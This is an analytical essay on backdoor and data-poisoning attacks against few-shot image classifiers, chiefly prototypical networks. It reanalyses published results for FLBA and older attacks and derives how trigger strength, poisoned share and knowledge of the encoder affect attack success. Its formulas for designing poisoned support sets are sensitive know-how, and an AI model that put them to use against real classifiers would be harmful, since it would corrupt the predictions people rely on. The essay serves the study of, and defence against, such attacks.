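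Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's failure on ProtoNets to the way a ProtoNet only compares embeddings and does not train on the support set. The geometry supports part of this explanation. A trained layer can give a large weight to the direction in which the trigger moves images, so a small but consistent difference can become decisive. A ProtoNet cannot do this. In the toy model, its weight for that direction is proportional to $qb$, and the triggered query has moved by $b$, so the trigger's effect grows with $b^2$, and a trigger that moves images half as far has a quarter of the effect.

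When $q=1$, the earlier condition for correctly labelled kingfishers, $b^2(2q-q^2)>2a^2$, becomes $b>\sqrt2\,a$, where $\sqrt2\,a$ is the distance between two class means. If the trigger moves an image by less than this distance, the attack fails even when all five kingfisher photographs carry the trigger.

But the lack of training cannot be the whole explanation, because FLBA worked on the same untrained classifier. The geometric explanation also includes the strength of the trigger. The t-SNE plot is consistent with this, but a direct test would measure how far each trigger moves image embeddings in the ProtoNet's encoder, relative to the distance between class means.

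The comparison between BadNets and FLBA does not settle the matter either, because the attacks differ in several ways. FLBA has a stronger trigger, but it also keeps the labels correct, alters all 25 photographs and pushes the other prototypes away. A cleaner experiment would put the BadNets patch through FLBA's second stage, or put FLBA's patch visibly on a few kingfisher photographs. Liu and colleagues do not report either experiment for a ProtoNet.

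Mislabelling is a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss of accuracy. If the trigger barely moves the embedding, a triggered woodpecker labelled "kingfisher" acts like an ordinary mislabelled photograph. In the toy model, relabelling one photograph of every other species as "kingfisher" reduces a clean woodpecker's margin over the kingfisher class from $2a^2$ to about $1.14a^2$. Real classes overlap, so a narrower margin causes more errors.

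Some of the figures are still hard to explain. Queries of the target class make up a fifth of the total, so even if BadNets had caused the ProtoNet to mislabel every one of them, BA would have fallen by only about 14 points. It fell by 20, so the classifier must also have mislabelled more images of other species. The toy model predicts that many of these would be labelled "kingfisher", with or without the trigger, which would raise the ASR well above 20%, but the measured ASR was 20.6%. Perhaps the classifier labelled other species as kingfishers while mislabelling some of the genuine ones, but without a breakdown of errors by class this is a guess. WaNet's BA of 26.3%, barely better than guessing, is odder still. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain it, because the other three attacks used them too.

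### How much of the 60% is due to the poison?

The clean row cannot serve as the control for FLBA because that row's trigger is unknown. Liu and colleagues report no other run that uses FLBA's own patch with a clean support set.

Some of the missing result can be calculated. With a clean support set, the shares of triggered queries assigned to the five classes add up to 100%, so the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over all five possible targets is exactly 20%, whatever the trigger does. If Liu and colleagues fixed the target in advance, the poison added about 40 percentage points, but they do not describe how they chose the target.

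The same arithmetic gives 20% for the clean figure, so 17.3% is slightly puzzling. The gap could be chance, particularly if the trigger sends most images in a task to the same class, which makes results vary a lot between tasks. It could also come from the choice of target or from leaving some queries out of the count. Whatever the reason, differences of three or four points between the rows of the table mean little.

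An average ASR also doesn't show how the attack behaves in a single task, which matters to an ecologist with one classifier. If the patch erases the image's content, as in Case 1 of the toy model, all triggered queries in a task receive the same label, and the ASR for that task is either 0% or 100%. An average of 60% would then mean that FLBA succeeded completely in about three tasks out of five. In one of those three, the target class would have received the triggered images even without poison. If the patch only adds to the image, success would be partial in most tasks.

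Liu and colleagues got the 60.1% result by altering every class, and they tested altering the target class alone only on Baseline++. The result also doesn't show, then, that an attacker who controls only the kingfisher photographs could succeed against a ProtoNet.

### Would other settings work better?

Liu and colleagues varied the patch's size and the two weights only on Baseline++. The table gives their full results for the weight $\lambda_1$, with $\lambda_2$ fixed at 1.5. The second column, calculated from the formula for the ideal direction, shows what share of the target's photographs would need a visible trigger to turn the prototype by about the same amount.

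| Weight $\lambda_1$ | Equivalent share with a visible trigger (derived) | ASR on Baseline++ | BA on Baseline++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 29% | 84.8% | 65.6% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 89.1% | 65.5% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 92.7% | 64.2% |
| 1.2 | 45% | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 94.4% | 63.1% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rises with the equivalent share, but most of the gain comes before the weight falls to 1.5. A ProtoNet's ASR might rise more steeply, since at 60.1% it has more room to increase. It might also lose more accuracy, because no trained layer adjusts to the displaced embeddings.

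Liu and colleagues say they set both weights to 1.5 in most experiments, but their main result for Baseline++, an ASR of 89.1% with a BA of 65.5%, matches the table's row for $\lambda_1=2$. Their tests of image pre-processing start from an ASR of 92.7% and a BA of 64.2%, which matches the row for $\lambda_1=1.5$. They evidently used both settings, and it is unclear which one produced the ProtoNet result.

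Enlarging the patch, which also raised the ASR on Baseline++, had little effect on BA. FLBA hides the larger patch in the support set, so the ecologist would not see it there, but anyone who looked at the triggered queries could. The largest patch tested, at 26 × 26 pixels, covers almost 10% of the image.

### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated the ProtoNet result as of October 2026. The closest later attack is *BAPFL*, which targets federated learning. *Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* describes a defence that uses the support set to adjust how the network extracts features, so that a trigger no longer matches what the attacker planned for.

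Liu and colleagues link to LibFewShot, the public library on which they built their experiments, but not to code for FLBA itself. Repeating the test would still take little computing power, since they trained the ProtoNet on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA 2080Ti. The missing control requires no further training, because it only involves running the same triggered queries again with the clean support photographs.

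## How few poisoned support examples are enough?

In theory, one poisoned photograph in five can backdoor a ProtoNet if the trigger is strong enough, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Liu and colleagues measured a 60.1% attack success rate (ASR) on a ProtoNet after altering all 25 support photographs, so their result does not show that one or two would be enough.

Claims that "a few" poisoned examples are enough can refer to their number or to their share of the data, and a small share of a large dataset can be many examples. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a repeat of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. About 75 poisoned photographs were enough, which is 0.15% of the training set and about 1.5% of the photographs labelled as the target class, but three times the size of the ecologist's whole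 support set. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that poisoning an even smaller share, one training example in ten thousand, gave an ASR of 50% on classifiers that use no labelled examples of the new classes.

In both cases a network trained on the poisoned data. A ProtoNet only averages its support examples, so poisoning a tiny share of them has little effect. If 1.5% of a class were poisoned, the trigger in the toy model would have to move each image by nearly six times the distance between two class means.

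The distance each poisoned example moves matters as well, because the prototype depends only on the average displacement.

### The breakdown point of the mean

An estimate's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean of K embeddings has a breakdown point of 1/K, because a single embedding that is far enough away can move the mean anywhere. A median has a breakdown point of about one half, which is also the limit for defences that guarantee a prediction against arbitrary changes to the support set. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences with ten examples per class, and none could guarantee any predictions against an attacker who poisons five.

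The breakdown point assumes that the attacker can produce any embedding, which isn't possible with real photographs. Pixel values have a limited range and the encoder is a continuous function of them, so its embeddings also have a limited range. Some encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. Replacing one of K photographs then moves the prototype by at most 2/K, or 0.1 in a 20-shot task. An attacker who wants the photograph to look normal can produce an even smaller range of embeddings.

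Ordinary photographs can still reduce accuracy if they are mislabelled. In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) mislabelled some of the support photographs in 5-way 10-shot tasks on miniImageNet. The more they mislabelled, the further ProtoNet's accuracy fell below that of a ProtoNet built only from the correctly labelled photographs. They warn that even one wrong label can badly hurt accuracy, but they measured overall accuracy rather than how often a backdoor succeeds.

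### How many examples a given trigger needs

The toy model gives the minimum trigger strength when the attacker puts the trigger on one of K correctly labelled kingfisher photographs. As before, $b$ is the distance the trigger moves an image and $\sqrt2\,a$ is the distance between two class means. The last column gives the trigger strength above which the classifier mislabels clean kingfisher photographs.

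| Photographs per class (K) | Poisoned fraction (q) | Minimum b/a | Minimum as a multiple of the distance between class means | Maximum b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 7.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 14.14 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4.53 | 3.20 | 28.28 |

For larger K, the minimum trigger strength grows roughly with the square root of K, so an ecologist who collects four times as many clean photographs only forces the attacker to find a trigger about twice as strong. A larger support set also makes the attack harder to detect through its side effects, because the prototype moves less and clean kingfishers are more likely to keep their label.

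The same condition shows how many photographs an attacker needs if the trigger's strength is fixed. Let $D$ be the distance the trigger moves an image, divided by the distance between two class means. For D above 1, the attack succeeds when

$$q > 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{D^2}}.$$

Rounding up to whole photographs gives these numbers:

| Trigger strength D | Needed out of 5 | Needed out of 10 | Needed out of 20 |
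|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A trigger whose strength is twice the distance between class means requires one poisoned photograph out of five, but three out of 20. A claim that one is enough for a 5-shot task may therefore be false for a 20-shot task with the same encoder and trigger.

Poisoning more photographs than necessary can narrow the range of b/a in which the attack works. In a 5-shot task, poisoning two instead of one lowers the minimum b/a from 2.36 to 1.77, but it also halves the maximum, from 7.07 to 3.54. With all five poisoned, the minimum and maximum are both 1.41, so no trigger works without making the model misclassify clean kingfishers.

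A trigger that erases the image's content needs less poison, but this attack too would work for fewer choices of target class as the support set grows. With one poisoned photograph in five, it would work if the target's clean prototype were up to 1.25 times as far from the trigger point as the nearest other prototype is. That limit falls to 1.11 with one in ten and 1.05 with one in 20.

These figures depend on the toy model's perfectly compact and equally spaced classes. Nobody appears to have measured D for a trigger on a ProtoNet's encoder, so it is unknown which row of the second table describes a real attack.

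### One photograph per class

In a one-shot task, the kingfisher prototype is the embedding of a single photograph. If that photograph carries the trigger, a triggered woodpecker is $b$ away from the woodpecker prototype and $\sqrt2\,a$ away from the kingfisher prototype, so the attack works only if $b/a$ is above 1.41. A clean kingfisher is $b$ away from its own prototype and $\sqrt2\,a$ away from the others, so it keeps its label only if $b/a$ is below 1.41. The attack therefore cannot work without also causing clean kingfishers to be misclassified. The classifier has no example of a kingfisher without the trigger, and a trigger strong enough to outweigh the species in a woodpecker photograph also outweighs it in a kingfisher photograph.

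The attacker can avoid this conflict with a faint perturbation that moves the photograph's embedding only a fifth of the way towards that of its triggered version. The limits on b/a are then the same as for one poisoned photograph in five.

Altering the other classes also helps the attacker. If the kingfisher photograph carries the full trigger and the attacker moves every other prototype away from the trigger by $0.2b$, both conditions hold for $b/a$ between 1.18 and 1.44. If the attacker also moves the kingfisher prototype only $0.2b$ towards the trigger, $b/a$ has no upper limit.

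FLBA combines faint perturbations with changes to every class, so nothing in the model implies that it should fail in one-shot tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a one-shot test on Baseline++ and measured an attack success rate of 77.1%, but they did not report one on a ProtoNet. The support set contained only five photographs, and the attack altered all of them.

### What the tests on Baseline++ show about numbers

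Liu and colleagues also tried FLBA on Baseline++ with up to 30 photographs per class. The ASR rose with the number of photographs and levelled off above about 15. FLBA altered the entire support set each time, which meant 150 photographs at 30 per class. The toy model predicted that larger support sets are harder to attack, but its first table holds the number of poisoned photographs at one, so the two results don't conflict.

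A ProtoNet might show a similar curve if every photograph were altered. Random differences between the photographs partly cancel when the classifier averages them, but a shift they all share stays the same size. With more photographs, the prototypes would reflect the attacker's shift more reliably, though each added photograph would help the attacker less once little random variation was left. This is a prediction from the geometry. Baseline++ trains a layer on the support set, so its curve may have other causes.

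In their comparison of classes, altering a photograph raised the ASR more, on average, if it belonged to the target class. Altering the five target photographs raised the ASR from 19.2% to 54.0%, or about 7 percentage points per photograph, while altering the 20 others raised it to 73.8%, or just under 3 points per photograph. An attacker who can alter only a few photographs therefore seems better off choosing those of the target class, even though altering the other classes had the larger total effect.

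Liu and colleagues also varied how many photographs they altered in the target class and in the other classes. In both cases, altering more photographs raised the ASR but hardly changed BA. Altering only one or two target photographs would therefore presumably give an ASR below 54.0%, even on Baseline++.

An attacker with a visible trigger cannot just poison every support image. Liu and colleagues tried six older attacks on Baseline++ at several poisoning rates. The attacks failed to implant the backdoor at low rates and reduced BA at higher ones. These rates are easy to misread, because 0.2 means one poisoned image per class in a dirty-label attack but one in total in a clean-label attack.

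### Varying the number on a ProtoNet

Wang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned photographs in attacks on ProtoNets, but without a trigger. They used feature collision, which targets a test image known in advance, on ProtoNets built on CLIP and DINOv2, large encoders released by OpenAI and Meta. The tasks had 5, 10 or 15 photographs per class. In one version, the attacker poisoned a set number of photographs in the wrong class whose prototype was closest to the test image. In a stronger version, the attacker poisoned that number in every class, and replaced photographs of the test image's true class with an image whose embedding was as far away as possible. They found that ProtoNets withstood only a small number of poisoned photographs.

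This attacker could change the pixels of the poisoned photographs without limit. The attacker also computed new poison for each test image, so each set of poison had to work on only one image. A backdoor attacker has neither advantage, so a number of poisoned photographs that is enough under these conditions may be far too small for a backdoor.

The abstract of Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner's *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* makes the broader claim that even a small subset of malicious examples significantly reduces accuracy. A later paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, gives figures for Simple CNAPs, a classifier that ends in a ProtoNet but also uses the support set to adjust its encoder. The attacker altered 20% of the images in every class, changing each pixel by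 at most 5% of the brightness range. Accuracy on new queries fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet photographs and from 71.4% to 8.9% on birds, but only from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits.

"Small" here means a small share of the support set. Support sets in these tests could contain up to 500 photographs, so 20% could mean 100 of them. In Simple CNAPs, the poison can also change how the encoder embeds the queries, which cannot happen in a plain ProtoNet. The paper mentions similar outcomes for plain ProtoNets but gives no figures.

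The number of poisoned examples can be misleading on its own, because the damage also depends on how they are made. In the same experiment, when the attacker put ordinary adversarial examples in the support set, again altering 20% of each class by the same maximum amount, accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell only from 52.2% to 42.8%. It fell to 14.8% when the attacker designed the poisoned photographs together and took into account how the classifier uses the support set.

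Changing the share of poisoned examples sometimes made much less difference. With larger pixel changes on CIFAR-100, the jointly designed attack reduced accuracy from about 54% to 3.2% when it altered the whole support set and to 3.6% when it altered half. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* nevertheless states, when discussing attackers who lack the victim's exact encoder, that the attack needs a high proportion of poisoned examples to be effective. This fits the tests without the exact encoder better than the tests with it.

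## Are prototypical networks more exposed than other few-shot learners?

Published tests suggest that backdoor triggers work less reliably on ProtoNets than on most other few-shot classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested FLBA on nine few-shot classifiers, and the attack success rate was lowest on the ProtoNet. However, their comparison has several weaknesses, and attacks that use wrong labels reduce the ProtoNet's accuracy more than that of the classifiers it was compared with.

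### The argument that a class mean is easier to attack

A ProtoNet gives every support photograph of a class equal weight, so an attacker with a copy of the encoder can easily predict how far the poison will move the prototype. To predict the effect on a classifier that trains on the support set, the attacker would have to simulate the training. A ProtoNet also has no later step that could discount an outlier.

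That last point assumes that training does discount outliers, which is often untrue. Baseline, for example, trains an ordinary linear layer on the embeddings. Each gradient step changes the weight vector of class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\sum_i\big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-p_k(x_i)\big)\,f(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathbf 1[y_i=k]$ is 1 if photograph $x_i$ has the label $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability the layer currently gives to class $k$. If the weights start at zero, every probability is 1/N, and the first step makes each weight vector proportional to the class's prototype minus the average of all the prototypes. Training therefore starts from something close to a ProtoNet. In later steps, photographs that already fit their labels have little influence, while one that does not fit keeps nearly its full weight. A mislabelled photograph gains influence as training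 goes on.

In theory, a ProtoNet can be more exposed than a trained linear layer when the poisoned photographs are correctly labelled, because training may lead the layer to ignore the trigger. Suppose, in the toy model, that one kingfisher photograph in five carries the trigger and every label is correct. Species alone separates the classes, and the linear layer with the widest margin between them has no weight in the trigger's direction. Long training tends to move a layer towards this solution. The ProtoNet's kingfisher prototype always includes a fifth of the trigger, so the attack succeeds once b/a exceeds 2.36.

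### The argument that it is harder to attack

The comparison reverses when the attacker uses wrong labels. If the attacker puts the trigger on one photograph of each other species and labels those photographs "kingfisher", then in the toy model a triggered woodpecker query has the same embedding as one of them. Any classifier that fits its whole support set must therefore label the query a kingfisher, however weak the trigger is. A linear layer can usually fit 25 photographs, because their embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

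Ordinary backdoors rely on this shortcut from trigger to label. A ProtoNet cannot learn it, because nothing forces the network to classify its own support photographs correctly. With one triggered woodpecker among five "kingfisher" photographs, the trigger works only once b/a reaches 1.89.

MAML gives the attacker another opening, because its gradient steps let poisoned support photographs change where triggered queries land.

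The shortcut should also protect accuracy, because a trained layer can link the wrong label to the trigger and still classify clean woodpeckers correctly. In a ProtoNet, the mislabelled woodpecker pulls the kingfisher prototype towards all woodpeckers. Dirty labels should therefore give a trained classifier a working backdoor with a modest loss of accuracy, while a ProtoNet should lose accuracy without acquiring a backdoor.

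### What older attacks did to the other learners

Liu and colleagues tested seven older attacks on Baseline++ and MAML, with the same kind of tasks as for the ProtoNet.

| Attack | Labels | Baseline++ ASR | Baseline++ BA | MAML ASR | MAML BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.2% | 71.4% | 18.1% | 65.2% |
| BadNets | wrong | 36.2% | 64.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% |
| Blended | wrong | 52.3% | 62.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% |
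| Refool | wrong | 69.8% | 65.3% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| WaNet | wrong | 59.7% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Label-Consistent | right | 14.5% | 55.1% | 26.4% | 62.3% |
| TUAP | right | 34.8% | 64.9% | 77.1% | 58.6% |
| Hidden Trigger | right | 26.8% | 59.3% | 21.7% | 56.5% |

The four dirty-label attacks reached 36% to 70% success on these two classifiers but stayed near chance on the ProtoNet, as expected from the shortcut argument. Success on the classifiers fell well short of 100% because real photographs differ in more than species and trigger, so a layer can fit a wrong label by memorising some other detail of the photograph.

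Two of the three clean-label attacks barely worked on either classifier. The Label-Consistent attack makes the target photographs harder to recognise so that the network has to rely on the trigger, but its ASR on Baseline++ was lower than the clean classifier's.

TUAP is the exception. On MAML its ASR was 77.1%, only four percentage points below FLBA's, though it reduced accuracy more. Its trigger is a universal adversarial pattern, and Liu and colleagues do not report a control with a clean support set, so some of that ASR may not be due to a backdoor.

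In the toy model, a ProtoNet is more exposed than a trained layer when a few correctly labelled photographs carry a visible trigger, but nobody appears to have tested this attack on both.

### FLBA on nine learners

Liu and colleagues ran FLBA on the three few-shot methods in their main test and on six others. The table lists all nine in order of ASR.

| Learner | What it does with the support set | ASR | BA without attack | BA after attack |
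|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | trains a last layer | 89.1% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| R2D2 | solves a regression for the last layer | 87.3% | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| Negcos | trains a last layer | 82.0% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| MAML | takes gradient steps on the whole network | 81.2% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| LEO | takes gradient steps on a compressed code for the parameters | 79.3% | 69.3% | 53.9% |
| RENet | compares embeddings, emphasising image regions that match | 68.2% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
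| DN4 | compares small regions of the query with those of each class | 60.6% | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| SKD | trains a last layer | 60.4% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| ProtoNet | averages embeddings | 60.1% | 69.9% | 61.6% |

The three metric-based learners, RENet, DN4 and ProtoNet, average 63%, against 80% for the other six. If the type of learner made no difference, an ordering at least this favourable to the metric-based ones would occur in four of the 84 possible arrangements, or about 5% of the time. This is suggestive at best, because there are only nine learners and they are not a random sample.

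SKD trains on the support set but was about as resistant as the ProtoNet, so such training does not always lead to a high ASR. DN4 had almost the same ASR as the ProtoNet, even though it does not average embeddings. These results therefore give no evidence that the class mean is a particular weak point.

FLBA can defeat a trained layer even though it keeps its labels correct. It alters every photograph, moving the target class towards the trigger and the others away from it, so the trigger's direction helps to separate the classes. If every photograph in a class moves by the same amount, each class in the toy model is still a single point. The widest-margin border between two such points lies halfway between them, where the ProtoNet also puts it, so the same trigger defeats both classifiers.

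The gap between 89.1% and 60.1% must therefore come from something the toy model leaves out. One candidate is the scatter within real classes, whose effect is easiest to see in R2D2, because its weights have a formula. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the embedding of one support photograph, and let each row of $Y$ have a 1 in the column of that photograph's class and 0 elsewhere. The prototypes are the columns of

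$$\tfrac1K X^\top Y,$$

while R2D2 uses weights of the form

$$(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The inverse shrinks the weights most in directions where the support embeddings vary a lot, perhaps because of pose or background. A small shift shared by all the photographs of a class can then count for more than it does in a class mean. This would explain why R2D2 is so exposed although it takes no gradient steps on the support set, but Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

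### Evidence from other attacks

Kato and colleagues also found a backdoor effective on MAML, which adds to the evidence from FLBA. An earlier, unrefereed version of their work, *Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Meta-Learned Few-Shot Classifiers* (2022), predates FLBA by almost two years. Their experiments do not show whether MAML is more or less vulnerable than a ProtoNet.

Results from a different attack seem to suggest that comparing embeddings is safer than training a last layer. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) studied four participants who jointly trained a few-shot model with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. One participant sent a single poisoned update, and the others then adapted the model to their own tasks using clean support photographs. On miniImageNet, after 500 steps of clean training, the adapted model still gave the target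 label to about half of the triggered images it had not seen. When the other participants replaced the last layer with a comparison modelled on matching networks, the figure fell to about 20%, which is chance.

However, besides changing the last layer, the defence also mixed the model's parameters with random ones, giving the random ones a weight of 70%, and then retrained the encoder. When Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri combined the same mixing with an ordinary last layer, the figure fell to 30%. The switch to comparing embeddings therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 30 percentage points. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the two versions did about equally well in most cases.

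The defence also reduced accuracy on new miniImageNet classes from about 50% to about 35%. An extended version of the study, *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022), adds photographs of celebrities' faces. On these, the defence reduced the backdoor's success on unseen images from 80% to 40%, twice the level of chance. A plain ProtoNet would use the poisoned encoder unchanged, so these experiments provide little evidence of how it would fare.

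### How fair is the FLBA comparison?

Each learner in the main FLBA test had a separately trained encoder. Liu and colleagues trained the ProtoNet and Baseline++ encoders with different optimisation methods, and the triggers also differed because they depend on the encoder. The results therefore do not show how much of the 29-point gap between Baseline++ and the ProtoNet comes from how each uses the support set.

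The encoder alone can change the ASR considerably. When Liu and colleagues ran FLBA on four of CLIP's image encoders, the ASR was 94.4% with ResNet50, 81.8% with the deeper ResNet101, and 99.9% and 99.8% with two encoders of another design. The dataset also matters. The ASR was 99.2% on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes, compared with 89.1% for Baseline++ on miniImageNet. The tieredImageNet test probably used Baseline++ too, as their supplementary tests usually did. Liu and colleagues report no ProtoNet result on tieredImageNet, and they compare learners only on miniImageNet.

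The attack may also be better suited to Baseline++, because Liu and colleagues explored its settings on that learner. The ASR of 60.1% comes from one attack, so it is only a minimum for the ProtoNet's exposure, and an attack designed for ProtoNets could change how the learners rank in the table.

A cleaner comparison would use the same encoder, poisoned support set and triggered queries throughout, and change only whether the queries are classified by class means, a trained layer or regression. Any difference in attack success rate (ASR) would then come from the final classifier.

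### Accuracy lost and control gained

ProtoNets seem especially exposed to only one of the two kinds of damage, the loss of accuracy, and the evidence for that comes from attacks that use wrong labels. The four dirty-label attacks reduced the ProtoNet's accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points. Each attack reduced accuracy less for Baseline++ (6 to 25 points) and MAML (about 11 points). This agrees with the argument that a trained classifier can attribute a wrong label to the trigger, which a class mean cannot do. The comparison assumes that Liu and colleagues poisoned the same number of photographs for all three learners, which they do not specify. Under FLBA, which uses correct labels, the ProtoNet lost 8.3 points, the median of the nine losses.

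Poisoned data without a trigger can also make other few-shot learners much less accurate. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) describes changes to a few support images that greatly reduce MAML's accuracy on new images or alter its predictions for a whole class. The paper attributes this vulnerability to the small number of examples and training steps, and all few-shot learners rely on a small number of examples.

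A trigger also seems to keep working longer in a learner that trains on its support photographs. Liu and colleagues further trained a backdoored Baseline++ classifier on the clean originals of those photographs, and after ten epochs the ASR was still above 80%. When they used clean images from another dataset, it was 77.5%. In a ProtoNet, by contrast, replacing the poisoned photographs with clean ones would produce new prototypes with no trace of the poison, and the trigger would have no more effect than it has on a clean classifier.

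## Does the attacker need to know the encoder?

In published tests, hidden poison works well when the attacker computes it with the victim's encoder, but it usually loses much of its effect when the attacker uses a different one. When Liu and colleagues computed FLBA's poisoned support set with one encoder and used it against another, the attack success rate was about 20%, which is chance. However, many users build classifiers on the same few public encoders, so an attacker may be able to obtain or guess the right one.

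### Why a perturbation may not carry over

A faint perturbation $\delta$ moves a photograph's embedding by approximately $J_f(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $J_f(x)$ holds the encoder's derivatives, meaning how strongly each pixel value affects each number in the embedding. Suppose the attacker wants to move the embedding in a direction $v$. The vector $w=J_f(x)^\top v$ gives the effect of each pixel value on that movement. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation raises the values where $w$ is positive and lowers them where it is negative:

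$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

An 84 × 84 colour photograph has 21,168 pixel values. Each contributes very little, but they all contribute with the right sign, so together they add up to a large movement.

Another encoder has different derivatives, and so a different vector $w'$. Where an entry of $w'$ has the opposite sign to the matching entry of $w$, the perturbation pushes the second encoder's embedding the wrong way. As a rough calculation, if the entries of $w$ and $w'$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the perturbation moves that embedding about $\rho$ times as far in the intended direction as a perturbation made for the second encoder would. If the two vectors are unrelated, the pushes in the right and wrong directions nearly cancel.

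In the toy model, the trigger strength b/a had to be at least 1.58 when attraction and repulsion were both 0.2. If the perturbations keep only a quarter of their effect in the victim's encoder, the minimum doubles to 3.16. The trigger would probably be weaker too, because the attacker computed it with an encoder other than the victim's.

A visible trigger avoids part of this problem. If the attacker puts the patch on the support photographs, the victim's encoder processes the same patch there and in the queries, so the prototype moves towards the region where that encoder maps triggered images. The attacker needs a patch that strongly affects many encoders but does not need to know which one the victim uses. FLBA loses this advantage because it hides the patch.

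Encoders can respond very differently to the same change. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compares five public encoders on 15 pairs of clean and altered images. In one version of CLIP, the average cosine distance between corresponding parts of the clean and altered images was only about 0.05. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid that version uses to divide an image. Its later experiments use DINOv2 because it responded more strongly.

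### FLBA with the wrong encoder

Liu and colleagues tested transfer among the four-layer Conv64F and the deeper ResNet12 and ResNet18. Poison made with a single source encoder had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 20%. Merging perturbations from several source encoders raised the ASR above 40%. They still describe the limited transfer as a significant challenge for their method.

The paper does not specify whether the merged perturbations included any from the victim's own encoder. If they did, the 40% would overstate what an attacker could achieve without that encoder. The paper also does not report benign accuracy for this test or name the few-shot classifier. It was probably Baseline++, which most of the supplementary experiments used.

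If so, an attacker without the encoder would have done better with an older attack such as Refool, which doesn't require knowing the encoder and reached 69.8% on Baseline++. However, Refool uses wrong labels, which a user could notice. The older attacks also stayed near chance on the ProtoNet, so no published backdoor attack on a ProtoNet's support set appears to have worked without access to the encoder.

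### Adversarial Support Poisoning

*Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* covers transfer in more detail, but for a different kind of attack, Adversarial Support Poisoning, which only aims to make the classifier mislabel ordinary queries. This attack has no trigger or target class, so the results below are accuracies, not backdoor success rates.

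The attacker first collects some labelled images to serve as practice queries. Let $x$ and $y$ be the support images and their labels, and $x^*$ and $y^*$ the practice queries and theirs. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(x^*;\,g(x+\delta,\,y)),\;y^*\big),$$

where $g$ is the step that turns a support set into a classifier, $h$ gives that classifier's predictions, and $L$ measures how wrong they are. As in FLBA, each pixel may change only up to a limit. The attacker computes gradients through $g$ and adjusts all the poisoned images together.

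In a ProtoNet, $g$ only averages embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient for a support image $x_i$ of class $k$ is

$$\frac1K\,J_f(x_i)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}.$$

All the poisoned images of a class push its prototype in the same direction, the one that increases the error fastest. The pixel changes that produce this push depend on the encoder's derivatives, so they may differ for another encoder.

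Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner tested the attack on Simple CNAPs, which extends a ProtoNet by rescaling and shifting features inside the ResNet18 encoder to suit the support set. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines several image collections. When the attacker used the victim's exact model and poisoned 20% of each class, accuracy on aircraft photographs fell from 78.5% to 0% for the practice queries and to 7.2% for new ones. Across the nine collections in their main comparison, accuracy on new queries fell by between 24% and 91% of its original value.

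They then computed poison for one ResNet18 and tested it on two classifiers with slightly different encoders. One used the same ResNet18 with the adjustment to the support set switched off. The other used a second ResNet18, trained on the same data under similar conditions, also without the adjustment. According to the paper, a classifier without the adjustment is effectively a plain ProtoNet. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-100 for the joint poison and for ordinary adversarial examples placed in the support set.

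| Victim's encoder | Share of support set poisoned | Clean accuracy | With joint poison | With ordinary adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | all | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Same network, adjustment off | all | 50.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Second ResNet18 | all | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| The attacker's own | half | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same network, adjustment off | half | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
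| Second ResNet18 | half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

Poisoning the whole support set remained very damaging with the second ResNet18. Poisoning half the set lost most of its effect, even on the same network with the adjustment off, possibly because the poison moves the prototypes much further than necessary in the attacker's own encoder. If only a fraction of that movement remains in the second encoder, it may be enough when every photograph is poisoned, but not when half are clean.

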